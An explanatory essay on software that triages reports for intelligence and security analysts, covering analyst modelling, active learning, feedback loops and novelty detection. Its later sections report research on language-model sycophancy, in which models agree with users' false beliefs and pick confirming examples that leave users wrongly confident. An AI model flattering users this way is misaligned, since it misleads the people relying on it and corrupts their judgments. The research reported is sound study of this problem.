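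The software compares each message with every stored fragment. A fragment matches if the message fills at least one of its blanks and contradicts nothing already filled in. The software can use a matching fragment once all its essential blanks are full. It then joins fragments that share a fact, such as Ramazi's account, into a larger network called a situation-specific scenario.

Ramazi appears in all three messages, so OmniSeer searches for everything else about him and finds two more messages. One lists eight trips to Amsterdam, Hamburg and Cairo in five months, and the other is about a man who paid cash for a storage unit. The system concludes that Ramazi is suspicious and alerts the analyst.

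The next step is to calculate the value of information, which shows which further fact would most reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the scenario puts the probability that Ramazi is a terrorist at 30%. An inquiry into the trips has a 40% chance of raising this to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. An inquiry into the storage unit would move it only to 35% or 25%, with equal chances. The trips are the better question because either answer would change the estimate a lot. By the usual measure, entropy, the first inquiry would reduce the uncertainty by about 0.21 bits on average and the second by about 0.01. These numbers are only an illustration, but OmniSeer also recommends following up the travel in the paper's example.

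The example may contain a mistake that Cheng and colleagues don't discuss. The search for Ramazi returned the message about the storage unit, although the man who rented it gave his name as Abdulla Ramzi and his address was in a different town from Ramazi's. If Ramzi and Ramazi are different people, a stranger's storage unit has been counted as evidence against Ramazi, a shopkeeper, and the probabilities calculated afterwards will be too high even if the arithmetic is correct.

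An analyst who disagrees with the conclusion can supply missing information, which OmniSeer prompts for and stores as a new fragment. For example, the analyst may know that Ramazi imports spices from Egypt, which would explain both the cheques and the trips to Cairo. The new fragment would connect food importing with foreign payments and travel, and the software would try it on later reports about other importers. Cheng and colleagues treat a disagreement as a sign of either an error, normally OmniSeer's, or knowledge the analyst had never written down. They describe no step in which a second person checks the new fragment, so the analyst's errors can enter the store too.

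### Evidence that no scenario explains

OmniSeer also looks for evidence that none of its scenarios explains well, because such evidence suggests that the store needs new fragments. Low probability alone doesn't identify this evidence, since any sufficiently detailed set of facts is improbable. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (Kim and Valtorta, 1995), which OmniSeer's developers cite for this step, gives the example of a program that classifies rocks. An odd sample might be a rare mineral that the program can handle, or it might be a moon rock, which the program can't.

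Their method compares the full model with a cruder "straw" model that leaves out some of the factors. If the straw model gives the evidence a higher probability than the full model does, the details in the full model are probably misleading in this case. The surprise index is the logarithm of the ratio of the straw model's probability to the full model's, so a positive value signals a conflict. In a made-up medical example, the full model associates one finding with women and another with men. For a patient with both findings, the full model gives the evidence a probability of 0.0452 and the straw model gives it 0.0619, so the program alerts the user.

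That alert is weak. If the full model is right, the chance that the straw model fits better by a factor of *r* or more is at most 1/*r*. The factor here is 1.37, so a result like this could occur in up to 73% of ordinary cases. A factor of 100 would limit false alarms to 1%, but that could still mean 10,000 in a stream of a million items. Whether an alert appears also depends on the straw model. When Kim and Valtorta add a positive X-ray to the example, their straw model still signals a conflict, but an older one that treats all findings as independent does not.

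Another limitation of OmniSeer is that its interest model filters incoming reports before the software compares them with any fragment. A report on a subject the analyst has never shown interest in may therefore never reach the surprise detector, even if no scenario could explain it.

### The 2004 test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested OmniSeer in May 2004 with three naval reservists who had a background in intelligence analysis. They spent four hours on each half of the system. To test the user model, they answered a set of queries with both OmniSeer and a commercial search tool made by Verity. They rated 44% more documents relevant with OmniSeer.

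| Documents rated relevant by | OmniSeer | Verity |
|---|---|---|
| All three analysts | 8 | 3 |
| Exactly two | 7 | 16 |
| Only one | 24 | 8 |
| Total | 39 | 27 |

All of OmniSeer's lead comes from documents that only one analyst found relevant. Among documents that at least two analysts found relevant, Verity led 19 to 15. Cheng and colleagues see the 24 documents as an encouraging sign that the software had learned what each analyst needed. That may be right, but one analyst who rated generously could have produced much of the gap, and OmniSeer also returned more unique documents. A better test would give each analyst some documents chosen with a colleague's model. If the analysts preferred the documents chosen with their own models, the software would have learned something specific to each of them.

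OmniSeer's modeling of knowledge did less well. The analysts wrote their own hypotheses about a set of messages and then rated OmniSeer's. They felt that they had produced more hypotheses, and that OmniSeer's were incomplete and often missed the most important information. They rated its hypotheses equal to their own in a third of cases, and gave them a middling score or better in seven of nine cases.

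A one-day test with three analysts can reveal faults in a system and show that analysts are able to use it. It can't show how large the benefit is or whether it would last, since one unusual analyst is a third of the sample. One of OmniSeer's developers had earlier tested the user model on the Cranfield collection, a standard set of aeronautics papers and queries. *Capturing User Intent for Information Retrieval* (Nguyen, 2004) reports that the model did about as well as the best traditional method of improving a search from feedback. But Cranfield has one fixed list of right answers for each query, so it can't show whether the software suits different people.

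### Learning interests from behaviour

Other developers in the same programme modelled only the analyst's interests. Their Analyst Modeling Environment represented an analyst as a set of concepts and relations, each weighted by the analyst's current interest in it. It used this model to steer a swarm of software agents through a collection of documents. In *Model-guided information discovery for intelligence analysis* (2005), Alonso and Li tested it on recorded traces of human analysts and reported that it outperformed the search engines of the time.

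A later version made the process of learning and forgetting explicit. Alonso, Bramsen and Li, in *Incremental User Modeling with Heterogeneous User Behaviors* (2010), give each concept a weight *W* between 0 and 1 and update it after every action:

- After an action that suggests interest, the new weight is *W* + *R* × *I* × (1 − *W*).
- After one that suggests a lack of interest, such as deleting a document, it is *W* − *R* × *I* × *W*.
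- If the concept does not come up, it is (1 − *A*) × *W*.

*R* is how much the type of action reveals, *I* sets the speed of learning, and *A* sets the speed of forgetting. A positive action also lifts a very low weight to a set minimum. The developers chose the values of *R* by judgment, using 1 for a search, 0.9 for copying text and 0.5 for opening a document. If "lathe" has a weight of 0.80 and *I* is 0.25, copying a paragraph about lathes raises the weight to 0.845, while deleting a document about them would lower it to 0.60.

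Forgetting keeps the model current, but the right speed is hard to choose. At the default *A* of 0.001, a neglected concept loses half its weight after about 690 actions, or roughly six hours of work at the two actions a minute that analysts logged in a later NIST test. At 0.01, another value the developers tried, it takes 35 minutes. The faster rate suits an analyst who has moved on to a new task, but is a poor fit for someone waiting for a rare signal, such as movement at a missile site that has been quiet for months. When there is nothing new to click on, the model reduces the concept's weight just as it would if the analyst had lost interest.

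Seven Navy Reserve analysts each worked on four tasks in that test. The researchers then used the interest models to identify which of the 28 sessions concerned the same task, with about 95% precision and recall. The most accurate models only counted words. This is good evidence that the models captured what the analysts were working on, but the researchers did not test whether the models helped anyone work better.

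### The same interests, different beliefs

Two people can share an interest in a subject and reach opposing conclusions about it. In an exercise that NIST recorded in 2007, eight analysts assessed where Iran's clerics stood on the country's nuclear policy. Two of them searched for and read such similar material that a clustering program always put them in the same group. One concluded that there was no deepening divide among clerics loyal to the revolution, while the other concluded that the clerics actively opposed the regime. A report of a cleric's protest would challenge the first analyst's view and support the second's, but an interest model would treat the two analysts alike.

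Two of OmniSeer's developers tried to capture this difference in a successor to its user model. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Enabling a Collaborative Problem-Solving Framework Through User Intent Modeling* (2009), by Santos and Nguyen, describes a network that separates goals, beliefs based on collected evidence, and "axioms", which an analyst holds because of training or bias. They tested it on four pairs of analysts by listing the goals that the model found in common for each pair. On average, 74% were relevant to the assigned question, compared with 43% for a plain list of interests. The test was small and measured goals, not beliefs. The software adds a belief only when the analyst states it, for example in a note on a document, so the model leaves out beliefs the analyst never writes down.

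### Analyst models in plain language

With a language model, an analyst's written instructions can replace much of this machinery. For example, an analyst can write "I know this firm's history, so show me only new shipments", and the software adds this to every request. Some security analysts already instruct their AI assistants this way. Analysts can read and change such instructions much more easily than a table of probabilities.

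Many systems also write their own notes about the user and retrieve the ones that resemble the current request. These notes go out of date, often without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but the assistant should stop suggesting bicycle routes. Similarly, a note that an analyst "covers missile procurement" might be out of date once the analyst asks for help with handover papers for a successor.

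Chao and colleagues built 400 such conflicts and tested each in three ways. They asked the model directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on the new situation. The best model they evaluated was right 55.2% of the time. Models often found the newer message but failed to act on it. The scenarios concern everyday life, and newer models may do better, but the cause also applies when a machine models an analyst. Software that retrieves notes by similarity will find the old note because it is about the right subject.

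Deleting old notes would create a different problem, because a note that is useless for a current decision can still be valid as history, as *PACMI* (2026) points out. An analyst who asks why a file was closed last year needs to know what was believed at the time. *PACMI* proposes recording which notes depend on which evidence, so that the software can withdraw a conclusion when the evidence for it changes and still keep the record.

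According to NC State, Missing Accomplice, the 2026 email-analysis dashboard, keeps analysts' working hypotheses in its reviewable layer of corrections. These stated hypotheses give the software better evidence of what an analyst thinks than a log of opened documents does. The layer also avoids a weakness of OmniSeer, which adds new fragments directly to the store it uses to interpret later reports. The team ran the dashboard on 2.3 million emails from 82,000 addresses with positive results, but NC State does not report a trial in which several analysts made conflicting corrections.

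### Adjusting help to expertise

Several recent systems try to estimate how well a person knows a field, which is easier to model than whether they know a single fact. The person's wording gives some clues. In *RecQuest*, a study of people shopping with a chatbot, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025) give the example of camera buyers: novices describe what they want to photograph, while experts name technical features. They also note that software needs to know a person's level of expertise to ask the right questions, but needs the answers to learn that level.

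*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) has the assistant ask the user about their background before it answers. *ExPerT* (2026) estimates expertise separately for each question, from the wording and how the user types. It measures success against users' ratings of their own expertise, which is a doubtful standard because people often misjudge what they know. For that reason, Kostric and colleagues compared such ratings with scores on a technical quiz.

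Expertise matters most when analysts judge a machine's reasoning in a field close to their own, where they know enough to feel confident but not enough to spot mistakes. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) add a profile of the user's strong, mixed and weak subjects to the language model's instructions. The model answers plainly in strong subjects and adds warnings about uncertainty in weak ones. The profile is a simple model of the user's reliability, but it is based on declared expertise rather than a record of the user's past judgments.

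The test used exam questions. When the user's profile listed computing as strong, 1 of 30 computing questions produced a warning. With a literature specialist's profile, all 30 did. On humanities questions, the computing profile produced 27 warnings out of 30 and the literature profile produced none. The same pattern of few warnings in strong subjects and many in weak ones appeared on four different language models, so the models clearly follow the instructions.

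The results for mixed subjects are less reassuring. The computing specialist's profile listed psychology, formal logic and econometrics as mixed, the category that Yang and Ma consider most prone to overconfidence. Warnings appeared on 73% of psychology questions, but only 13% of logic questions and 3% of econometrics questions. Yang and Ma think this suggests that the model responds to each question's content as well as to the label. It could equally mean that the warnings are missing where a computing specialist most needs them. The study had no human participants, so it measures when warnings appear, not whether they improve decisions.

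### Who can see the analyst model?

An analyst who can't inspect the model can't tell why a report failed to appear. The system in the *Case Master* report had a "My Model" button that showed users what the model had recorded about them. In a demonstration, a user read encyclopaedia pages about Iraq and Baghdad, and the button then showed interests that included the Ottoman Empire. The user may only have skimmed past those words. If the entry is wrong, the button lets the user notice the mistake, but correcting it also requires a way to edit the model. Uncorrected errors could push other subjects out of the queue, and personalised selection already tends to narrow what people see.

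To model what an analyst knows, software has to watch the analyst closely. *Case Master* used a browser extension that logged searches, page visits and copied text, and *ExPerT* uses keystrokes. The resulting model can be sensitive even if it contains no secret documents, and other people may want to look at it. If simple word counts can reveal which sessions concern the same task, anyone who obtains the models could learn which analysts are working on the same target.

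An employer can also use the models to judge the analysts. Santos and Nguyen describe an experiment that used user models like OmniSeer's to look for insider threats, meaning staff who act against their own organisation. The researchers altered the records of five of the eight analysts in the Iran exercise to simulate such insiders. Two of the three detection measures found four of the five. Two measures also raised false alarms about two innocent analysts. The remaining measure raised none, but with only eight innocent people in the test, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 30%. Because real insiders are rare, even a rate of 1% would put about 100 innocent people under suspicion in an agency of 10,000.

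This use conflicts with letting analysts inspect and edit their own models. Analysts need that access to correct false entries, but a dishonest analyst could use it to remove the evidence. Keeping each edit as a visible correction, as Missing Accomplice does, would let the analyst fix the selection without erasing the earlier record. It would not determine who else may read that record, or for what purpose.

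## How does the machine learn from the analyst, and how can that learning go wrong?

An analyst who marks items in the queue is also training the reasoner. In most systems the training runs as a cycle:

1. Score every new item with the current model.
2. Choose which items to show, up to the number the analyst can read.
3. Collect the analyst's label for each one, such as "relevant" or "irrelevant".
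4. Refit the model on the labels so far.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

In active learning, the software chooses which items a person labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that in card fraud, labelling a payment and investigating it are the same act. Each investigation may catch a fraud and also supplies an example for training the model later, but the best payment for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other.

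### Three ways to choose

Showing the analyst the highest-scoring items gives the most hits today, but many of the labels only confirm what the model already predicted, and none test its low scores. Uncertainty sampling shows the items with scores nearest 50%. This gives fewer hits today, but the model usually improves faster because each label settles an unclear case. Random selection finds almost nothing when important items are rare. If 1 item in 10,000 matters, 500 random items a day will include one about every 20 days. But random selection is the only one of these rules that can reach an item the model has confidently scored too low.

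In triage, the first two rules often pick the same items. If nothing scores above 50%, the highest-scoring items are also the ones nearest 50%. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports that, for card payments, picking the most likely frauds also taught the model the most. This overlap may explain that result. In *ADVISE* (2023), which tested the rules on screening research papers, both gave screeners more relevant papers than random selection did.

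### Continuous active learning in legal review

Companies in a lawsuit may have to search a million documents for the relevant ones. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared the three rules on eight such searches, four from a research competition and four from real legal matters. Between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents were relevant. In place of a human reviewer, a program supplied labels from earlier reviews, including their mistakes.

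All three methods used the same learning algorithm and worked in batches of 1,000 documents. Continuous active learning started with results from a keyword search, then repeatedly showed the reviewer the highest-scoring unread documents and refitted the model. The second method started the same way but showed the documents whose scores were most uncertain. The third trained on random documents. In the second and third methods, training eventually stopped and the reviewer then read down the final ranking.

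| Rule for choosing documents | Documents read to find 75% of the relevant ones (range) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 4,000–18,000 | 9,500 |
| Most uncertain | 5,000–18,000 | 11,000 |
| Random | 7,000–99,000 | 36,000 |

The last two rows assume that training stopped at the ideal moment, which nobody would know in practice. In one search, stopping uncertainty sampling after 2,000 documents raised the total from 7,000 to 237,000. Continuous active learning doesn't require that decision, although somebody still has to decide when to stop reading. The method does depend on a good start. One search whose first 1,000 documents were random began with only two relevant examples and needed 637,000 documents instead of 6,000.

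Some lawyers objected that a non-random training set would bias the model against certain kinds of document. Cormack and Grossman replied that a random set can do the same. In a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant, a random set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets. There is a 37% chance that none of these would be relevant, so the model might classify all spreadsheets as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman found it hard to imagine such a bias lasting through continuous active learning, which continues after the easy documents have run out.

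That reply is convincing for a fixed collection. In a stream, new high-scoring items arrive every morning and fill the queue, so the analyst may never reach the odd ones. As a compromise, *FunnelAL* (2026) shows the likeliest items until average precision over three batches falls below 70%, then mixes in exploration. A triage queue with 3.6% precision would trigger that switch at once, so a SOC would need a different threshold.

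Legal review is moving from trained classifiers to language-model agents that search, classify and summarise over many steps. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) warns that one early misclassification can carry into hundreds of later decisions. It is less clear whether the agents find more relevant documents. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported 87.7% recall for a generative AI tool and 64.4% for a trained classifier on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found that the two figures described different tasks. Junior lawyers had checked the classifier's selections and thrown out many that an expert considered relevant, while nobody had checked the generative tool's. With the lawyers' check applied to both, recall was 64% for the classifier and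 59.5% for the generative tool. Without it, recall was 97.2% for the classifier and 88% for the generative tool, though reaching the classifier's figure required a lot of reading.

A version of continuous active learning trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels roughly matched the generative tool. It also agreed with the expert slightly more often than the lawyers did, which suggests that a model can average out some of the errors in the labels it learns from. Cormack and Grossman have promoted this method for over a decade, and the expert found only 73 relevant documents in the test sample, so the result is better evidence that the two tools performed about equally than that either was superior.

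### AI² and the first weeks without labels

A security team often starts with no labelled attacks. *AI²* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore drew the analyst's daily list from two sources. Half came from outlier detectors, which need no labels because they only look for unusual behaviour. The other half came from a classifier trained on the analyst's labels so far. Unusual behaviour is often innocent, and the classifier learned from the labels which kinds were malicious.

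Researchers tested AI² by replaying 12 weeks of logs from a large online platform, with a limit of 100 investigations a day. The outlier detectors alone found 42 of 318 known attacks, while AI² found 143, or 211 when it started with 28 days of earlier labels. The advantage took time to appear. With 200 investigations a day, AI² found 35% of attacks in the second week and 22% in the third, slightly fewer than the outlier detectors' 39% and 26%, probably because half its list of cases to investigate came from a classifier that had seen very few attacks. By the twelfth week, AI² found 86.8% and the outlier detectors found 7.9%.

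These figures are shares of reported attacks only. Veeramachaneni and colleagues acknowledge that unreported attacks count as normal activity in their data. The classifier therefore learned to treat such attacks as harmless, and the scoring counted this as correct.

### When the organisation changes its mind

AI² kept its old labels as it added new ones, which assumes that the old labels are still right. But triage criteria change. An internet address that analysts escalated last month may be harmless noise once the company has blocked it. To account for this, *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) discards old examples and builds a new training set from recent decisions each time the system retrains.

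REFINE has no classifier to refit. It rewrites the plain-language instructions that a language-model agent follows during triage:

1. A language model drafts instructions from 100 recent alerts and the analysts' decisions on them.
2. The agent applies the instructions to a batch of five alerts, chosen to include its mistakes, with missed threats first.
3. The model revises the instructions after reading the agent's reasoning. The system rejects any revision that lowers recall on the batch.
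4. After many rounds, the system picks the most accurate version that misses none of the threats among the 100 alerts. If there isn't one, every alert goes to a person.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four kinds of alert from a company's SOC, using 150 later alerts of each kind. REFINE missed no threats in three of them. In the fourth, alerts about suspicious programs running on company machines, it missed 19% of threats, while a rival method that kept accumulating rules missed 42%.

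In one of the three successes, accuracy on alerts about stolen passwords still fell from 91% on the training set to 54% on the later alerts, because most of the harmless alerts in the later set came from programs that had not appeared in training. The agent escalated about 70 of the 131 harmless alerts, which wastes analysts' time but is much safer than dismissing attacks.

The perfect scores are based on small numbers of threats. One later set contained only five, and a filter that misses a quarter of all threats would still catch all five about 24% of the time. The experiments also count as a threat whatever the analysts escalated. If analysts wrongly start dismissing some kind of alert, their mistake will enter the instructions in the next round. Discarding old examples also removes rare attacks that have not occurred recently from the training set. The experiments cover a single round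 of learning, so they don't show how these problems develop over repeated rounds.

### Why misses stay missed

The model learns from the filter's false alarms because the analyst sees them and marks them as irrelevant, but it gets no correction for items the filter misses, because nobody sees or labels them. A mistaken "irrelevant" on the dental firm's customs form could therefore hide similar purchases indefinitely. Some systems make this worse by treating every unread item as irrelevant, which trains the model to miss more items like those it has already missed.

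Luck can have the same effect as a mistake. Suppose that two sources each send dozens of reports a day, that one in five reports from each source matters, and that an analyst has time to read ten a day. On the first day the reasoner shows five from each source. After that, it divides the ten slots in proportion to how many of the reports read so far from each source mattered. If two from source A mattered on the first day and none from source B did, source A gets all ten slots, and source B can never catch up because nobody reads its reports. The chance that exactly one source has any reports that matter among those shown on the first day, and so shuts out the other, is 44%.

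The analyst would notice nothing wrong, because ten reports from source A give an average of two hits a day, the same as five from each source. But the analyst would miss any information that only source B had.

Giving each source a free hit at the start would prevent the immediate lockout, but the split would still depend on luck. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with a model of a police officer who visits one of two districts each day. An urn holds red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

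If crime is equally common in both districts, the long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With one of each, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the visits. With ten of each, the share usually settles between about 29% and 71%. More data does not correct the split, because early luck determines where the officer collects it.

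Small real differences have an even larger effect. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the visits. Someone who only wanted to maximise hits might accept that, but Ensign and colleagues want visits in proportion to crime. An analyst whose two sources cover different subjects also has reason to keep reading both.

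Information from outside the loop can help correct its errors. Residents report crimes regardless of where the officer is, much as a partner agency might report something that the reasoner had dismissed. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two Oakland districts, the busier district should have received 56.7% of visits but eventually received all of them. Its share falls to about 60% under the model's formula if residents' reports count as much as the officer's own finds, assuming that residents report crime equally well in both districts.

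Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that removes the error in their model. If 90% of visits go to one district, the system ignores 90% of the crimes the officer finds there and 10% of those in the other. For the two sources, this has much the same effect as comparing hits per report read instead of total hits. But it can't help source B, because nobody reads it and so there are no finds to reweight.

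### Random exploration

The simplest protection is to reserve some slots for items that the model would not select. If one slot in ten always goes to the less-read source, source B will produce a hit about every five days and can regain more slots. When the sources are equally good, reserving the slot does not reduce the number of hits. If only 5% of source B's reports matter, it reduces the number by about one a week.

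Sampling at random from everything the filter dismissed is much less efficient. In the customs example, reading ten dismissed records a day would turn up an important one about once every 475 days. Reserving slots for each source or type of item is better because it leaves no group unread. Many customs offices already inspect a small random sample of shipments to learn about new kinds of fraud.

Random selection also makes it possible to estimate how common important items are overall, provided that every item has a known chance of selection. A selected item that had a 1% chance then counts as 100 items. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) applies this idea to US tax audits. Its method lets officials trade revenue against the precision of their estimate of total tax evasion. The paper's results suggest that officials could recover more money than they do now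 while keeping the estimate unbiased.

### Stray's two feedback loops

So far the analyst's labels have been honest judgments of each item, even if sometimes mistaken. Much of the feedback that real systems use is weaker. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) considers software that picks reports for intelligence analysts without waiting for a query. Nobody can define "relevant" precisely enough for a program, so such software usually relies on clicks, ratings and reading time. These signals often correlate with a report's value, but an analyst may click on a report because its title is striking or because it is at the top of the list.

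Some of the resulting errors are fairly easy to correct. Designers can estimate how often people would have clicked on a report in a lower position, for example. Stray is more concerned about two feedback loops that work through the analyst's beliefs:

- **The selection loop.** The reports an analyst reads shape what the analyst believes. Those beliefs affect what the analyst clicks on, and the software responds by showing more of the same. If one analyst's clicks also count towards what colleagues see, a whole team can drift together.
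- **The collection loop.** Analysts help decide what an agency collects next. If they believe that a subject matters, the agency gathers more on it, and the growing pile of reports makes it look more important still. This loop is slower, but Stray thinks it may do more damage because it changes what evidence exists at all.

For the second loop, Stray draws on Paul Pillar's account of US intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Pillar compares an agency's work to turning over rocks in a field that has too many to check. When policymakers keep asking about certain rocks, the agency looks under those, and the volume of reporting makes whatever it finds seem a bigger part of the problem than it is. The pressure in that case was political and no software was involved, but a biased filter could direct attention the same way.

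The evidence for the first loop comes mostly from simulations, which typically assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen. Stray acknowledges that evidence of cause and effect on real platforms is scarce, and that studies which paid people to stay off social media found that polarisation rose in some settings and fell in others. The title's claim that AI learns to lie is a warning about more capable systems, and the article does not document a case of it.

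### Would quality ratings break the loops?

Stray argues that giving analysts more settings is unlikely to help, because few people adjust them and people rarely notice their own bias. His main remedy is for trained people to rate a sample of what the software selects, using the standards that US agencies already apply to finished intelligence. The ratings would show whether average quality is falling. They could also train a second model to predict how a rater would score any report, and the software could then rank reports partly by that predicted score. YouTube and Facebook do something similar with user surveys.

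Stray concedes that skilled raters are expensive and that their ratings would be few compared with clicks. He leaves open who would do the rating, which scale they should use, and whether they should judge single reports or whole selections. The raters also have biases, so the software could at best become as unbiased as a careful analyst.

A rough calculation suggests that sparse ratings are enough to monitor an agency but too few to monitor each analyst. Suppose that raters judge 20 selections a day as adequate or inadequate, at 15 minutes each, which takes five hours of skilled work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share judged adequate from 70% to 60%, they would need about 350 ratings before the change and 350 after it, or about 18 working days for each period. If the ratings are spread over 50 analysts, the same test for any one of them would take about three and a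 half years per period. Stray's prediction model is meant to make up for the missing ratings, but a predicted rating is another stand-in for value, and it will be least reliable for the unusual analysts and subjects that have few ratings.

The remedy also does little about missing labels. Every report in a selection can be accurate, well sourced and relevant while the selection leaves out the evidence against the analyst's view. A rater can notice this only by looking at items the software did not show.

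### Machines that agree with the analyst

Stray expected this kind of software to become conversational, like a research assistant. It can then learn the analyst's beliefs more directly, because analysts often state a working hypothesis when they ask for help. Language models tend to agree with users' stated beliefs, even false ones, which is called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when users stated a wrong opinion, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

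Batista and Griffiths show that a model can mislead a perfectly rational user in this way with only true statements. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the dental firm is a front. The assistant produces three records, each twice as likely to exist if the firm is a front. If the records were a fair sample, the analyst would be right to raise the estimate to 92%. But if the assistant chose them because they fit the hypothesis, it might have found three such records either way, so they are very weak evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that when a machine draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, each user grows more certain, but the average belief across many users does not change.

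They tested this by giving 557 people a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was "three even numbers". In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and rated their confidence out of 100. They received another example in each of the first two rounds. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with different instructions for different groups.

| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
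|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. People shown random examples did far better, although 70% of them still failed, and much of the benefit was that they stopped being sure of a wrong answer. More people in this group also dropped out before rating their final confidence. The puzzle took about five minutes and had no stakes, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a trained analyst with weeks to spend, or with a newer model.

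The mechanism would be hard for an analyst to spot, because the misleading examples were all valid. Checking each record against its source, as Missing Accomplice allows, would turn up no errors. An analyst could keep the hypothesis out of the search by asking for every shipment the firm received in two years and discussing what the records mean only afterwards. The search would also have to exclude any stored notes about the analyst's views. Asking the assistant to argue the other side may be a weaker safeguard. Only half as many people found the rule with contradicting examples as with random ones, and the advantage of contradicting examples over confirming ones could have been chance.

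Sycophancy also makes analysts' ratings of their own tools less reliable. Rathje and colleagues (2025), whose work Batista and Griffiths summarise, found that users rated flattering answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering model again. If an agency retrains its assistant on such ratings, the assistant will probably become more agreeable. This is a good reason to have Stray's sampled ratings done by people who don't know what the analyst hopes to find.

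## Are people better than machines at recognising novel situations?

If the analyst and the reasoner can mislead each other, through the analyst's labels and the reasoner's selections, what does the analyst add? The usual answer is that machines apply known patterns quickly, while people notice when a case fits no pattern. The strongest form of this argument is that a trained filter scores an item by its resemblance to past items, so when an item resembles none of them, the filter has no basis for judging it but still produces a score. A person knows what a lathe is for, can find it odd that a dental firm wants rocket steel without having seen such a case before, and can stop working through the queue to ask somebody.

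This argument treats novelty as one thing, but items can be new in different ways:

- An outlier is far from all past data, such as a customs form for a machine that no firm in the country has imported before.
- Unexplained evidence fits none of the current hypotheses, although each piece may look ordinary. A dental firm that buys a lathe, hires a chemist and rents a shed beside an airfield has done three unremarkable things.
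- A familiar-looking item can have a new meaning. If a weapons buyer takes over the dental firm and orders the same lathe as before, the new form will match the old, harmless ones.

OmniSeer's surprise detector was an attempt to catch unexplained evidence. Most automated methods look for outliers.

### What an outlier score measures

The simplest detectors turn each item into a list of numbers and measure its distance from past items. If a firm's shipments average $20,000 in value with a standard deviation of $5,000, a $60,000 shipment stands out because it is eight standard deviations from the average. A $21,000 shipment of rocket parts labelled as dental equipment is only 0.2 standard deviations away, so the detector will miss it unless another measurement, such as weight, is unusual.

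Other detectors estimate density, which is how common similar items were in the past, and flag the rare ones. This can fail badly with images. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes a model that learned the density of a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model then gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new photographs from the original set, so a rule that flags low density would have treated the house numbers as more familiar.

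Many systems reuse an existing classifier and treat low confidence as a sign of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that such a classifier has only learned what separates the known classes. A model trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the picture has features that distinguish cats from dogs. They find that larger models and more training data don't remove the problem.

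*Falsehoods* recommends comparing how likely an item is under the familiar data with how likely it is under some alternative. The method is sound, but somebody has to specify the alternative, which is hard when nobody has seen the new thing yet. Perfect detection is also impossible in general when new and familiar items can look the same, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes.

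### When the same item means something else

Outlier scores cannot detect a change in which items matter if the incoming items' features look the same as before. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes a change in P(*x*), the mix of incoming items, from a change in P(*y*|*x*), the chance that an item with given features matters, where *x* is an item's recorded features and *y* is its correct label. Software needs labels to detect a change in P(*y*|*x*) alone.

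Suppose 1% of lathe forms used to matter and 10% now do, but the forms look the same as before. No distance or density score would change. Labels would reveal the change quickly, because among 60 investigated forms, the chance of finding at least three that matter would be about 2% at the old rate and 95% at the new one. But if the filter dismisses these forms, nobody investigates them, so they never get labels.

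An analyst who reads only the form has no advantage over the reasoner. To do better, the analyst needs information the form leaves out, such as a news report that the firm has changed hands. This advantage shrinks once the reasoner can search company registers and the news.

### Two discoveries by volunteers

Some of the best evidence for human sensitivity to novelty comes from astronomy. The online project Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers to classify galaxies by shape, and more than 100,000 people worked through almost 900,000 objects from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. One of them, a Dutch schoolteacher named Hanny van Arkel, noticed a strange cloud beside a spiral galaxy and asked about it. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, argue that the cloud, now known as Hanny's Voorwerp, is gas lit by a quasar, an extremely bright galactic core, that has since faded. If so, it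 was the first such light echo detected.

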